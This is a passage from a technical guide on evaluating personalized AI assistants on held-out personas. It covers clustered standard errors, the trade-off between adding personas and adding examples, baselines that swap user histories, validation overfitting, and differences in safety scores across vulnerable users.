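After separating the training and test sets, the evaluator has to decide how many personas to test on and how many examples to take from each. One request from each of ten people is better evidence of how an assistant will do with new users than ten requests from Ana, because an assistant that suits Ana will tend to do well on all ten of hers.

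### How grouping widens the error

The score on example i from persona p can be written as

yₚᵢ = μ + aₚ + eₚᵢ

where μ is the average over all the users the product might serve, aₚ is the distance of this persona's own average from μ, and eₚᵢ is the remaining variation from one request to the next. Let B be the variance of a, which is the variance between personas, and W the variance of e, which is the variance within them. A test with m personas and n examples each averages m independent values of a and mn independent values of e. Averaging independent values divides their variance by their number, so

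Var(average) = B/m + W/(mn)

More examples per persona shrink only the second term. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the share of the total variance σ² = B + W that lies between personas, so B = ρσ² and W = (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting these gives

Var(average) = σ²/(mn) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance that mn independent examples would have. The second is the design effect, and dividing mn by it gives the effective sample size.

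In the invented dataset, 120 examples have both a new persona and a new context. We assume that the assistant satisfies 70% of the requests in these examples and that ρ is 0.2. Each score is 0 or 1, so σ² is the average times one minus the average, or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the measured average, and it is the typical distance between that average and the true one. The table shows the standard error for these 120 examples and for 120 examples spread over more people.

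| Test set | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 personas, 10 examples each | 2.8 | 43 | 7.0 |
| 24 personas, 5 examples each | 1.8 | 67 | 5.6 |
| 60 personas, 2 examples each | 1.2 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 120 personas, 1 example each | 1.0 | 120 | 4.2 |

An evaluator who ignores the grouping of examples by persona will report an error of 4.2 points in every row. With twelve personas the true error is 7.0 points, and collecting more examples from the same people reduces it only a little. Fifty examples each, or 600 in all, bring it down to 6.1, and no number of examples can bring it below 5.9. Twenty-four personas with five examples each bring the error below 5.9 with a fifth as much data. Adding personas therefore improves an estimate of the average over new users more than adding examples from each persona does, although a score for Ana alone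 still needs plenty of examples from Ana.

The standard error grows when logs contain uneven numbers of examples per persona. The formula still holds if n is replaced by the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of examples. If one of the twelve personas supplies 65 of the 120 examples and the others supply five each, the design effect rises to 8.3 and the standard error to 12 points. Discarding 60 of that persona's examples would cut the standard error to 7.9 points. Averaging the twelve personas' own averages gives 7.8 points without discarding anything, though the result then describes the average user rather than the average request. OpenAI's cap of 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT limits the same problem.

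### How large ρ is likely to be

At an average of 70%, a ρ of 0.2 means that the personas' true scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is a large spread. If ρ were 0.05, the standard deviation would be 10 points. The standard error would then be 5.0 points for twelve personas with ten examples each and 4.3 points for sixty personas with two each, so recruiting more people would help much less.

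Published tests of language models seldom report ρ, but readers can sometimes estimate it from other figures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, computed with and without grouping. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions concern the same passage, and in MGSM the same question appears in several languages. Dividing the grouped standard error by the ungrouped one and squaring the result gives the design effect, which yields an approximate ρ if we treat the groups as equal in size.

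| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error allowing for groups | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |

These groups are passages and translations, so we can infer little about people from the values. But the values show that ρ can differ fivefold between tests, so an evaluator should estimate it from her own data.

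ρ can be estimated from the validation personas. Suppose there are eight, with 50 examples each, an overall average of 70%, and individual averages with a standard deviation of 21 points, or a variance of 0.044. Chance variation from having only 50 examples per persona accounts for W/50, or about 0.003, of that variance. This leaves 0.041 for B, and dividing by 0.21 gives a ρ of 0.2. With only eight personas, the estimate is very rough. Even if personas' averages follow a normal curve, a 95% interval for ρ runs from about 0.1 to 0.85, so it is safer to plan for a value towards the upper end of what seems plausible.

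### Two contexts say almost nothing about contexts in general

The 120 examples are also grouped by context, and they come from only two contexts, the coding helper and the car's voice assistant. Suppose the assistant's true scores vary across contexts with a standard deviation of 10 points. Sampling only two contexts then contributes a standard error of 10/√2, or 7.1 points. Combined with the 7.0 points from the personas and their requests, as the square root of the sum of squares, this gives a total of about 10 points. Adding more personas would not reduce the 7.1 points that come from the choice of contexts.

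The evaluator doesn't know how much scores vary between contexts and has only two scores to estimate this from. If the assistant satisfies 60% of requests in one context and 80% in the other, the 95% interval for the average over all contexts is 70% plus or minus 127 points, which includes every possible score. If the scores are 69% and 71%, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 13 points, but two scores can easily be this close by chance. The evaluator should present the 70% as a result for new users of the two contexts tested, a coding helper and a car assistant, and report each score separately.

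### Standard errors that allow for grouping

Evaluators don't need to know ρ to calculate an error for a finished test. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists have long used for grouped data. With N examples in all and an overall average ȳ, the formula is

SE = (1/N) × √( Σₚ ( Σᵢ (yₚᵢ − ȳ) )² )

The inner sum adds up the differences between a persona's scores and the overall average. If nearly all of Ana's scores are above that average, the differences add up to a large total before squaring, and she contributes a lot to the error. If her scores fall on both sides, the differences mostly cancel. When every persona has the same number of examples, the result is almost the same as treating each persona's average as one observation.

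Correcting for grouping can make a great difference. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a method that combines a limited number of human labels with a model's predictions, much as an evaluator might have people check some of an automatic grader's verdicts. For two estimated coefficients, 95% intervals that ignored grouping contained the true value in only 21% to 54% of runs. Intervals that accounted for grouping contained it in 91% to 96% of runs in all settings but one. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also found, in a simulation repeated 500 times, that ordinary intervals were too narrow and clustered ones reached 95% coverage.

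Whether to cluster the standard errors depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that one good reason to do so is that the population of interest includes groups that the sample doesn't. They simulated ten million units in 100 groups and randomly treated half of the units. The treatment raised the outcome in half of the groups and lowered it equally in the rest, for an average effect of zero. They then drew a random 1% of the units, which included some from every group, and repeated this 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, so their intervals contained the true effect every time but were far wider than necessary. If the 100 groups had been randomly drawn from 1,000, however, the clustered errors would have been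 right. The sample would look the same in both cases, so the data can't show which standard errors to use.

In a test on unseen personas, B usually belongs in the variance because the twelve personas represent many users who aren't in the test. If a company's only customers are those twelve people, it has sampled everyone it cares about, so B drops out and the error with ten examples per persona is 3.7 points instead of 7.0. Similarly, a company that will only ever use its ten existing contexts, and tests in all of them, has no unsampled contexts to allow for.

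The groups should also match how the evaluator drew the sample. If she drew employers and then several employees from each, she should group by employer. If she drew individuals at random from the whole user base, grouping them by country as a precaution may only inflate the standard error, as Abadie and colleagues warn.

### When there are few personas

Twelve personas are too few to use clustered standard errors without adjustment. The formula divides by the number of personas where it should divide by one less, which makes the error about 4% too small with twelve. Software then typically multiplies the error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval, but that multiplier is right only when the spread is well measured. With twelve personas, it should be 2.20. Even if the personas' averages follow a normal curve, the uncorrected interval will contain the true average only about 91% of the time. With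 two groups, such as the two held-out contexts, the figure is about 60%.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites the economists Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50 groups. According to the paper, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time when there are 11 to 20 groups, which agrees with the calculation above. With both corrections, the 95% interval for the invented block is about 55% to 85%.

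Scores of 0 and 1 don't follow a normal curve, so the problem can be worse. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated tests with known true averages to measure how often different intervals contain the true average. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formulas for large samples.) They drew 100 true averages and generated 200 datasets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true average 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in groups and the datasets were small, the ordinary and clustered intervals did not contain the true average at the intended rate. Neither did intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the existing dataset.

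The last result matters because software makes the bootstrap easy to use. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups instead of single examples, which is right for grouped data. But if the test has twelve personas, every new dataset is drawn from the same twelve, so drawing more datasets adds no information about other personas.

Only one method reached the right coverage at every size when Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions. It is a Bayesian model with two unknowns, the overall average θ and a number d that is large when the groups are alike. Each group's own success rate follows a beta distribution around θ, and the model works in four steps:

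1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from a prior, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data.
2. Calculate how probable each pair makes the observed number of successes in each group.
3. Draw again from the 10,000 pairs, choosing the more probable ones more often.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting values of θ.

This takes a fraction of a second and avoids a flaw in the ordinary formula, which gives an error of zero when the assistant gets everything right.

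The simulation was a hard test for the older methods because the grouping was strong. In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), and the values of d that Bowyer and colleagues drew give an average ρ of about 0.6, three times the value in the invented example. The simulation also favoured their own method, which assumed the same distribution of d that had generated the data, though the method still came close to its target when they tried other distributions for θ. An evaluator who uses their code should check the prior, which puts only a 2% probability on ρ being below 0.2. If she has good reason to expect weak grouping, she should allow for larger values of d, or her interval will probably be too wide.

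### Comparing two versions on the same personas

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Testing this takes fewer personas than measuring either version's average score, provided both versions answer the same requests from the same personas. The evaluator can then subtract one version's score from the other's for each persona, which largely cancels out differences in how hard the personas are to please.

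Suppose twelve personas each make ten requests to both the old and new versions. The new version satisfies two more requests for two personas, one more for four, the same number for four and one fewer for two, an average gain of 5 percentage points. The differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their average has a standard error of 10/√12, or 2.9 points. Testing the versions on separate groups of twelve, each with a standard error of 7.0 points, would give the difference a standard error of 9.9 points.

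The paired result is still inconclusive. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 11.4. To find out beforehand how many personas she needs, the evaluator can adapt Miller's formula for sample size by treating each persona's difference as one observation:

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (smallest difference worth detecting)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 5 points, this gives 7.84 × 100/25, or about 32 personas. Twelve personas are enough to detect only differences of about 8 points or more. In Miller's example, which uses independent questions and plausible but invented variances, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

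Pairing helps less when the change suits some people and annoys others. If shorter answers please Carla and irritate Ben, the differences vary widely even when their average is zero, and only more personas will reduce the error. Tests of personalization are likely to have this problem, since a personalized assistant is designed to treat people differently. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula for groups of unequal size, which needs the same care when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary paired interval also contained the true difference less often than it should on small datasets.

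### What a persona costs

Sixty personas with two examples each are the better test, but they may cost far more than twelve with ten. A new participant has to be found, screened and introduced to the task before she rates anything. If recruiting one costs as much as r further examples, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

n = √( r × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

examples per persona. With ρ at 0.2 and recruitment as cheap as a single example, that is two each. If recruitment costs as much as 25 examples, it is ten each, so twelve personas with ten examples would be a sensible purchase after all. The same money would buy only fifteen personas with two examples each, and the error would be 9.2 points instead of 7.0.

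Synthetic personas are easy to generate, so an evaluator can use hundreds. But if one language model wrote them all, a small standard error means only that the average is precise for the kinds of personas that model writes.

Further answers to the same request are the easiest data to collect, but they reduce only the error that comes from the assistant's randomness. In an example from Miller where the questions vary widely in difficulty, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Because repeated answers add no new requests or people, they are worth collecting only when the assistant's answers vary a lot between attempts.

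With a fixed dataset, the model can't train on the personas used for testing. In the invented dataset, raising the number of test personas from 12 to 24 reduces the number left for training and validation from 48 to 36, a loss of 1,200 examples. Since the test examples can't be used for training, the evaluator may as well score all of them. The error is then 6.1 points with 12 personas and 4.3 with 24.

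Rotating the held-out personas, as with contexts, avoids much of this loss. The evaluator divides the 60 personas into five groups of twelve and tests each group on a model fine-tuned on the other 48. The error falls to about 2.7 points. This figure is approximate because the five training sets overlap. The average also describes five similar models rather than the one the company will release. The extra rounds of fine-tuning may take little compute for a small adapter but too much for a large model.

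### Training needs different people too

Training and testing compete for personas because both benefit from variety. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied reward models that adapt to individual users. For losses between 0 and 1 and a model fixed in advance, they proved that the measured loss differs from the true loss over all users by at most

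( g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + B) ) ) / (3m)

with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). The expression in the inner brackets, divided by m, is the variance of the average derived earlier. The bound therefore behaves as that variance does, and for a given total number of examples it is lowest with one example per person.

This first result concerns a fixed model, so it applies directly to a test set. It doesn't assume a normal curve, and is loose as a result. For the invented block, it guarantees with 95% probability that the measured score is within 32 points of the true one. With sixty personas and two examples for each, the margin is 15 points. A second bound covers a model chosen using the data, as in training, and contains the same two sources of variance. In the paper's experiments, too, the adaptive model's advantage grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed.

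Training on more people helps only if they want different things. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) describes each user's taste as a set of weights on features that all users share. If the features are brevity and formality, Carla might put nearly all her weight on brevity and Ben most of his on formality. The model has to learn both the features and the weights from users' choices between answers. Kang measures the model's regret, which is how much less a user values the model's top choice than her own.

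Kang proved that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the model is in use, if the users' weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change some user's best answer. Without that coverage, the regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The proof assumes, among other things, that every user prefers her best answer to the next by some minimum margin. A simple way to get the coverage is to choose users whose weights span all the features, which takes at least ten users for ten features. A thousand users who all trade brevity against formality in the same proportion would span only one direction.

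In a simulation with ten features and ten users, the model made most of its mistakes early and total regret levelled off. With 10, 50 and 100 users, regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of training examples grew. The simulated users followed the theory's assumptions, and the published runs don't include a case without diversity, so they illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The theorems also concern a fixed set of users who both supply the feedback and receive the answers. They don't prove that a model trained on diverse people will suit a new user, although it probably couldn't learn about a taste that nobody in training had.

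The evaluator should therefore consider which personas she moves to the test set, as well as how many. If P14 is the only one of the 60 who wants short, formal answers and is placed in the test set, the model has no training examples of that combination. Its poor score on P14 is fair evidence that it may do poorly for users with rare preferences.

### Many people or many examples

Researchers often use two datasets for personalized reward models, PRISM and Reddit TL;DR. PRISM has many users with few examples each, drawn from conversations in which people from many countries rated language models' answers. Reddit TL;DR has far fewer users but many examples from each, in which annotators chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) removed users with too little data from both datasets, assigned half of the remaining users to training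 and kept the other half as new users. They also divided each user's data in half, so that new users had some examples for adaptation and others for the test. They repeated the procedure with 20 random splits.

| | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,287 | 40 |
| Data per user | About 6 dialogues | About 3,750 pairs |
| New users in each split | About 640 | 20 |
| Test data per new user | About 3 dialogues | About 1,875 pairs |
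| Accuracy of an existing reward model on new users, % | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Standard deviation over the 20 splits, points | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The existing model, Skywork-Reward V1, was not fine-tuned on either dataset, so its accuracy changes between splits only because the test users and their examples change. We can use these changes to estimate the effect of grouping pairs by user. Twenty Reddit users supply about 37,500 test pairs, and if these were independent, the standard error would be 0.25 points. The actual spread across splits is three times that, and even this understates the uncertainty about new annotators, because every split draws half of the same 40 people. Correcting for this raises the standard error to about 1.1 points, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.01.

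With so many examples per person, even this tiny correlation produces a design effect of about 20, so the 37,500 pairs are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones. A similar calculation for PRISM gives an error of about 0.5 points. Its roughly 640 new users, with three dialogues each, therefore give a more precise estimate of the average than 20 annotators with nearly two thousand pairs each.

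The low ρ is not a safe estimate for an assistant, because the Reddit annotators were all judging summaries and the model was not tailored to any of them individually. People who want different kinds of answer from an assistant could easily vary more.

Reddit TL;DR is still the better dataset for studying how quickly a model learns one person's taste, because it has enough data from each annotator to both adapt the model and test it. Cai and colleagues trained on only 100 or 150 pairs from each training user and adapted to each new user with 50, to imitate people who give little feedback. An evaluator can discard examples in this way, but can't add annotators to a dataset that has only 40.

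## Comparing with the right baselines

Suppose the assistant satisfies 77% of requests from the twelve new personas, and the evaluator supplied a written profile with each request. The score doesn't show whether the assistant used the profiles. Carla wants one plain sentence, but so does almost everyone who talks to a voice assistant in a car, so a model that ignored her profile would satisfy her there too. The participation gap doesn't show this either, because a model that ignores every profile may do equally well on new and familiar users. To find out, the evaluator has to change or remove the profiles and score the assistant again.

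Models can score well above chance on a test of personal preferences without any information about the person. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, and had a language model write two answers to each, one that met the user's particular wishes and one that avoided them. With no information about the users, the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues think this is because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. Their human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0), which makes the right answer easier to guess. Adding the users' raw histories to the input lowered accuracy.

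Five baselines help separate the possible explanations for a good score. All five use the same test users and requests.

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| A model trained and tested without user information | What the information adds to what a model can do without it |
| The full model, with the information removed only at test time | How far this particular model depends on the information |
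| The full model, with a random other user's history | The damage done by a wrong history, including wrong topics |
| The full model, with a similar user's history | What the user's own history adds to what similar people share |
| The untrained starting prompt, with the user's own history | What the training added |

The first baseline requires another round of training. The others only require running the test again.

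### A model trained without user information

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text, for instance on politeness or offensiveness. Their five datasets contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, the rater's ID number, or both.

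On new texts rated by people in the training data, adding personal attributes to the text-only model improved its performance, and adding ID numbers improved it far more. For people who were not in the training data, adding either made a negligible difference at most. The model with attributes still beat an untuned model on these new people, so a researcher without the text-only baseline could easily have credited the attributes for the improvement.

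Orlikowski and colleagues also found that the attributes mostly helped with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique. That combination identified the rater, so the model could draw on that person's ratings from training, which it can't do for a new user.

### Removing or replacing a user's history

Romanova and colleagues compared the first four baselines on a LaMP task in which a model sorts a news article into one of 15 categories, given six of the user's past articles. A small trained network compresses the past articles and the new one into eight vectors (lists of numbers) that go into a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained this system three times and tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users, nearly all of whom were also in the training data.

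To find similar users, they converted each history into an embedding and paired users to maximize total similarity. They also built artificial histories from several other users' articles, choosing articles that matched the user's own in category and were as close as possible in content.

| History at test time | Accuracy, % | Lead of the user's own history, points |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 | |
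| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1 | 2.3 |
| None, removed only at test time | 74.5 | 4.8 |
| A random other user's | 69.2 | 10.1 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 | 3.6 |
| Assembled from other users' articles | 78.4 | 0.9 |

Removing the history only at test time makes the history look twice as valuable as it is. The model had learned to rely on a history, so without one it did worse than a model trained without histories. A company deciding whether to collect histories needs the 2.3-point figure, because its alternative is a model trained without them.

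Swapping in a random user's history produces the largest difference in accuracy, 10.1 points, but it is also the most misleading comparison because most of that difference is harm from the wrong history. The model was 7.9 points less accurate with a random user's history than the model trained without histories, and only 2.3 points more accurate with the right one.

A random user's history does harm largely because it covers other subjects. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the six articles with their category names, the user's own categories still beat a random user's by 8.7 points, or 86% of the difference seen with the articles themselves. The user's own history beat having no history only on the 850 articles whose category also appeared in that history, where it led by 9.7 points. On the other 755 articles, it made accuracy slightly worse. The model was apparently using the history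 to predict which subjects the user covers, which is useful but different from knowing a formatting preference, such as Ana's liking for bullet points.

Swapping in a similar user's history removes much of the mismatch in subject, and artificial histories remove more. The user's own history leads the artificial ones by 0.9 points, which is small enough that it could be chance. This suggests that most of what the model used from the history was common to many people. The user's own history still has value, since the researchers needed it to find or build the replacement.

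A swap can also lower a score just by disrupting the format of the answers. Romanova and colleagues checked for this by counting answers that exactly matched a category name, and at least 99.6% did with every history in the table.

### Other people's records as examples

In an earlier study on LaMP, *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave a model relevant records from other users' histories. Compared with no history, these records helped on two tasks and hurt on four. Choosing records from the user's own history worked better on most tasks, so relevance to the question was not enough.

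A past record can still help simply by showing the model what a good answer looks like. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a history raised the log-probability that a frozen model gave to the user's actual answer. The user's own records raised it by 0.041 per token, other users' records on similar subjects by 0.024, and random users' records by 0.012. Other users' records on similar subjects therefore provided more than half of the apparent benefit of personalization.

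Swapping in another user's information can understate the value of that information if it enters the system in more than one place. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, compared small models that choose the best of 64 candidate answers for a user. Giving these models another user's settings or examples changed the overlap between the chosen answer and the user's own text by at most 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute this to the language model having already used the right user's profile to write the candidates. An evaluator who wants to test the whole system has to replace the profile both when the candidates are written and when one is chosen.

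### The advantage on new users

To test performance on new users, Romanova and colleagues split the 323 users in half, trained on one half and tested on both, then swapped the halves and repeated this. Three training runs each way gave six models. For every user, three models had been trained on that user's half and three had not, so easier articles in one half can't distort the comparison between familiar and new users. Given the user's own history, the models were 78.4% accurate for familiar users and 73.8% for new ones. The table shows how many points higher accuracy was with the user's own history than with each alternative, with 95% intervals.

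| Alternative | Familiar users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| None, removed only at test time | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A random other user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| A similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Assembled from other users' articles | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For new users, scores were 0.65 points higher with their own histories than with a similar user's, with an interval that includes both zero and a benefit of about two points. The drop from 3.2 points to 0.65 is also uncertain, because the intervals overlap. New users' own histories raised scores by only 0.8 points compared with no history, but by a clear 7.9 points compared with a random user's. A team that ran only the random swap might have announced that its system personalizes well.

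The true benefit may be even smaller than 0.8 points. Romanova and colleagues didn't train a model without histories on each half, so they measured the benefit by removing the history only at test time. In the main experiment, that method overstated the benefit by about 2.5 points.

The difference between familiar and new users may arise because a history helps the model identify someone it was trained on. In a further experiment, the researchers paired each user with one similar user and used that person's history in place of the user's own throughout training. This model reached 78.9%, almost as much as the model trained on the users' own histories, but fell to 76.1% when it was given the users' own histories instead. The borrowed history may have identified the user, much like the unique combinations of attributes in *Beyond Demographics*. The model could also have learned from the subjects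 in the borrowed history, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the same reason, an evaluator testing new personas should take the replacement histories from other new personas. If she replaces Carla's history with Ana's, and Ana was in the training data, the model may link the history to what it learned about Ana in training and answer as Ana would like. That would make the swap look more harmful than it would with another new persona's history.

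Romanova and colleagues point out several limits of their study. Each model in the split experiment trained on only half of the users, which alone could have weakened its performance on new users. LaMP has since replaced the task with movie tagging, and the histories contain only six articles. In a small trial on movie tagging, accuracy for new users was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, but they come from a single training run, and this trial also lacked a model trained without histories.

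Another of their results is more favourable to personalization. They put the histories into the prompt as ordinary text and used the frozen model without any training. On the news task, it got 66.2% right with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's and 60.7% with none. Every user was unseen in this setup, so new users' histories can improve accuracy, even if the trained system made little use of them.

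### The untrained starting prompt

Training can raise a score for reasons unrelated to users, such as teaching the model the right format. To see what training added, an evaluator compares the finished system with the original, giving both the same user information. The baseline for a fine-tuned assistant is the original model with the user's profile in its prompt, and the baseline for an optimised prompt is its first draft.

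Byrne and colleagues used this baseline to test their shared instruction for turning a user's history into a persona. They wrote the first version by hand, then had the language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, revise it repeatedly based on the mistakes the instruction led to on 40 training users. They kept the version that scored best on 30 validation users and tested it on 200 others, with one question each. They also repeated the process with the histories shuffled among the training users, so that every persona in training described the wrong person. At test time, they gave this second instruction the right histories.

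| What the model received | News categories, accuracy in % | Product ratings, average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 64.5 | 0.500 |
| A persona from a random other user's history | 66.5 | 0.565 |
| A persona, starting instruction | 77.5 | 0.400 |
| A persona, optimised instruction | 76.5 | 0.425 |
| A persona, instruction optimised on mismatched histories | 74.0 | 0.425 |
| The user's 20 most relevant past examples | 79.0 | 0.250 |

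The optimised instruction scored 12 points higher on news than the model with no user information, but the first draft, before optimisation, had already gained 13. The two instructions differed in correctness on only 28 of the 200 news questions, and the first draft was right on 15 of these. The 95% interval for the effect of optimisation runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 4.5, so a modest benefit remains possible. The optimised instruction also did not clearly beat the one trained on mismatched histories. It got five more news questions right, which could easily be chance, and the two tied on ratings.

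Whether a persona was written from the right user's history probably did matter in Byrne and colleagues' experiment, but their validation set was too small to detect the effect. They recalculated the validation score with the right and wrong histories and got 83.3% and 80.0% on news, a difference well within chance. They concluded that the score was insensitive to whether a persona matched its user, so optimising against it could not have taught the system to adapt. But this check used only two questions from each of 30 users, and the interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to 11.7 points. On the 200 test users, a persona written to a fixed instruction scored 74.5% from the user's own history and 66.5% from a random user's.

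### What this means for validation personas

Validation scores on the news task were also much too high. Byrne and colleagues optimised nine versions of the instruction, varying the number of training users and the amount of history. On average, these versions scored 9.4 points higher on the 30 validation users than on the 200 test users. An evaluator who reported the validation score would have claimed 85% accuracy, but accuracy on the test users was 76%.

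The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting, since they had picked each version for its validation score, but that is probably only part of the reason. The validation questions may also have been easier. Even with the wrong histories, the optimised instruction scored 80.0% on the validation users, while personas from random users' histories scored 66.5% on the test users. The validation questions came from users' past records, whereas the test used LaMP's separate questions. Validation and test personas should get the same kind of questions, or the evaluator won't know how much of a gap comes from her own choices.

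The validation scores were also little help in choosing between versions. The version with the highest validation score, 87.2%, scored 75.5% on the test, in the middle of the nine. Across all nine, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.47, which could be due to chance. The test scores ranged only from 74.0% to 77.5%, and 200 questions are too few to distinguish scores that close, so there may have been no real differences between the versions.

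The same problem would arise with the eight validation personas in the invented dataset. If the difference between two versions varies across personas as much as in the earlier paired comparison, a new version would need a lead of about 8 points before the 95% interval excluded zero. With 24 validation personas, about 4 points would be enough. The evaluator should therefore include the starting prompt among the candidates and keep it unless another version beats it by more than the margin of error.

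She should also score the starting prompt on the validation personas with their histories shuffled. If the score hardly falls, she needs more validation personas, or questions whose answers depend more on the user, before she starts optimising.

### Where user information helped

Raw histories made the judgements worse in *Personalized RewardBench*, but short profiles can improve them. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict which of two answers a real user had preferred. Adding a profile of seven broad facts, such as the user's age group, region and education, raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% that human judges achieved. Most of the gain was on pairs where the better answer suited the user's preferred style; accuracy on these rose from 62% to 76%. The profile made no difference on pairs that depended on recognising the user's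 current state or underlying need.

Hong and colleagues also used scrambled profiles in a separate comparison of answers that assistants wrote with and without the user's profile. A judge that couldn't see the profile preferred the answers written without it 62.5% of the time. Showing the judge the true profile reduced this to 54.8%, and showing it a scrambled profile instead undid 57% of that drop. So more than half of the effect depended on the judge having the right profile, while the rest appeared even with a wrong one.

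The largest benefit in the study by Byrne and colleagues came from showing the model past examples. On product ratings, putting the user's 20 most relevant reviews and their ratings in the prompt reduced the average error to 0.250 stars, compared with 0.425 for the optimised persona. The interval for the difference, 0.095 to 0.260, is well above zero. Three reviews worked nearly as well as 20, with an error of 0.290. A short persona can describe Ben as a strict critic, but his reviews show that he gives three stars to things he likes. On news categories, the 20 examples had no clear advantage over a persona.

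Byrne and colleagues didn't try retrieving reviews by other people, so some of the benefit may come from seeing any rated reviews of similar products. A similar user's reviews would be the right comparison.

Romanova and colleagues tested their compressed histories on the same rating task and found almost no benefit from using the user's own history. The error was 0.436 stars with that history, 0.446 with a random user's and 0.447 with none. Their language model was about a tenth of the size, and it received the first six reviews in the history rather than the most relevant ones. One system can therefore fail to use a history that would help another on the same task, so a null result from these baselines applies only to the system tested.

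## Reporting results for individual personas

An assistant that satisfies 77% of requests from new personas might satisfy about 77% of each persona's requests, or nearly all requests from some personas and very few from others. A company needs to know which is true, especially if a bad answer could hurt someone.

The same advice can be safe for one user and risky for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three models common questions about health and money without telling them anything about the user. Professionals in the two fields had invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once for each client, so only the information about the user changed between ratings.

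| Model and subject | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

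One of the highly vulnerable clients was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym, and the answer recommended regular weighing and smaller portions, mentioning eating disorders only at the end. The judge scored the answer 5 ("safe") without the client's profile and no more than 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. GPT-5's financial scores average 4.6 across the three vulnerability levels, which hides the 3.2 for the most vulnerable clients.

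The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge against human experts, and their instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for the least vulnerable. That could explain up to one point of the roughly two-point drop. The instructions allowed no adjustment for users of medium vulnerability, but their health scores still fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points. In a second experiment, adding up to five facts about the user to the question made the answers safer for the most vulnerable users but didn't close the gap.

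### What ten examples per persona can support

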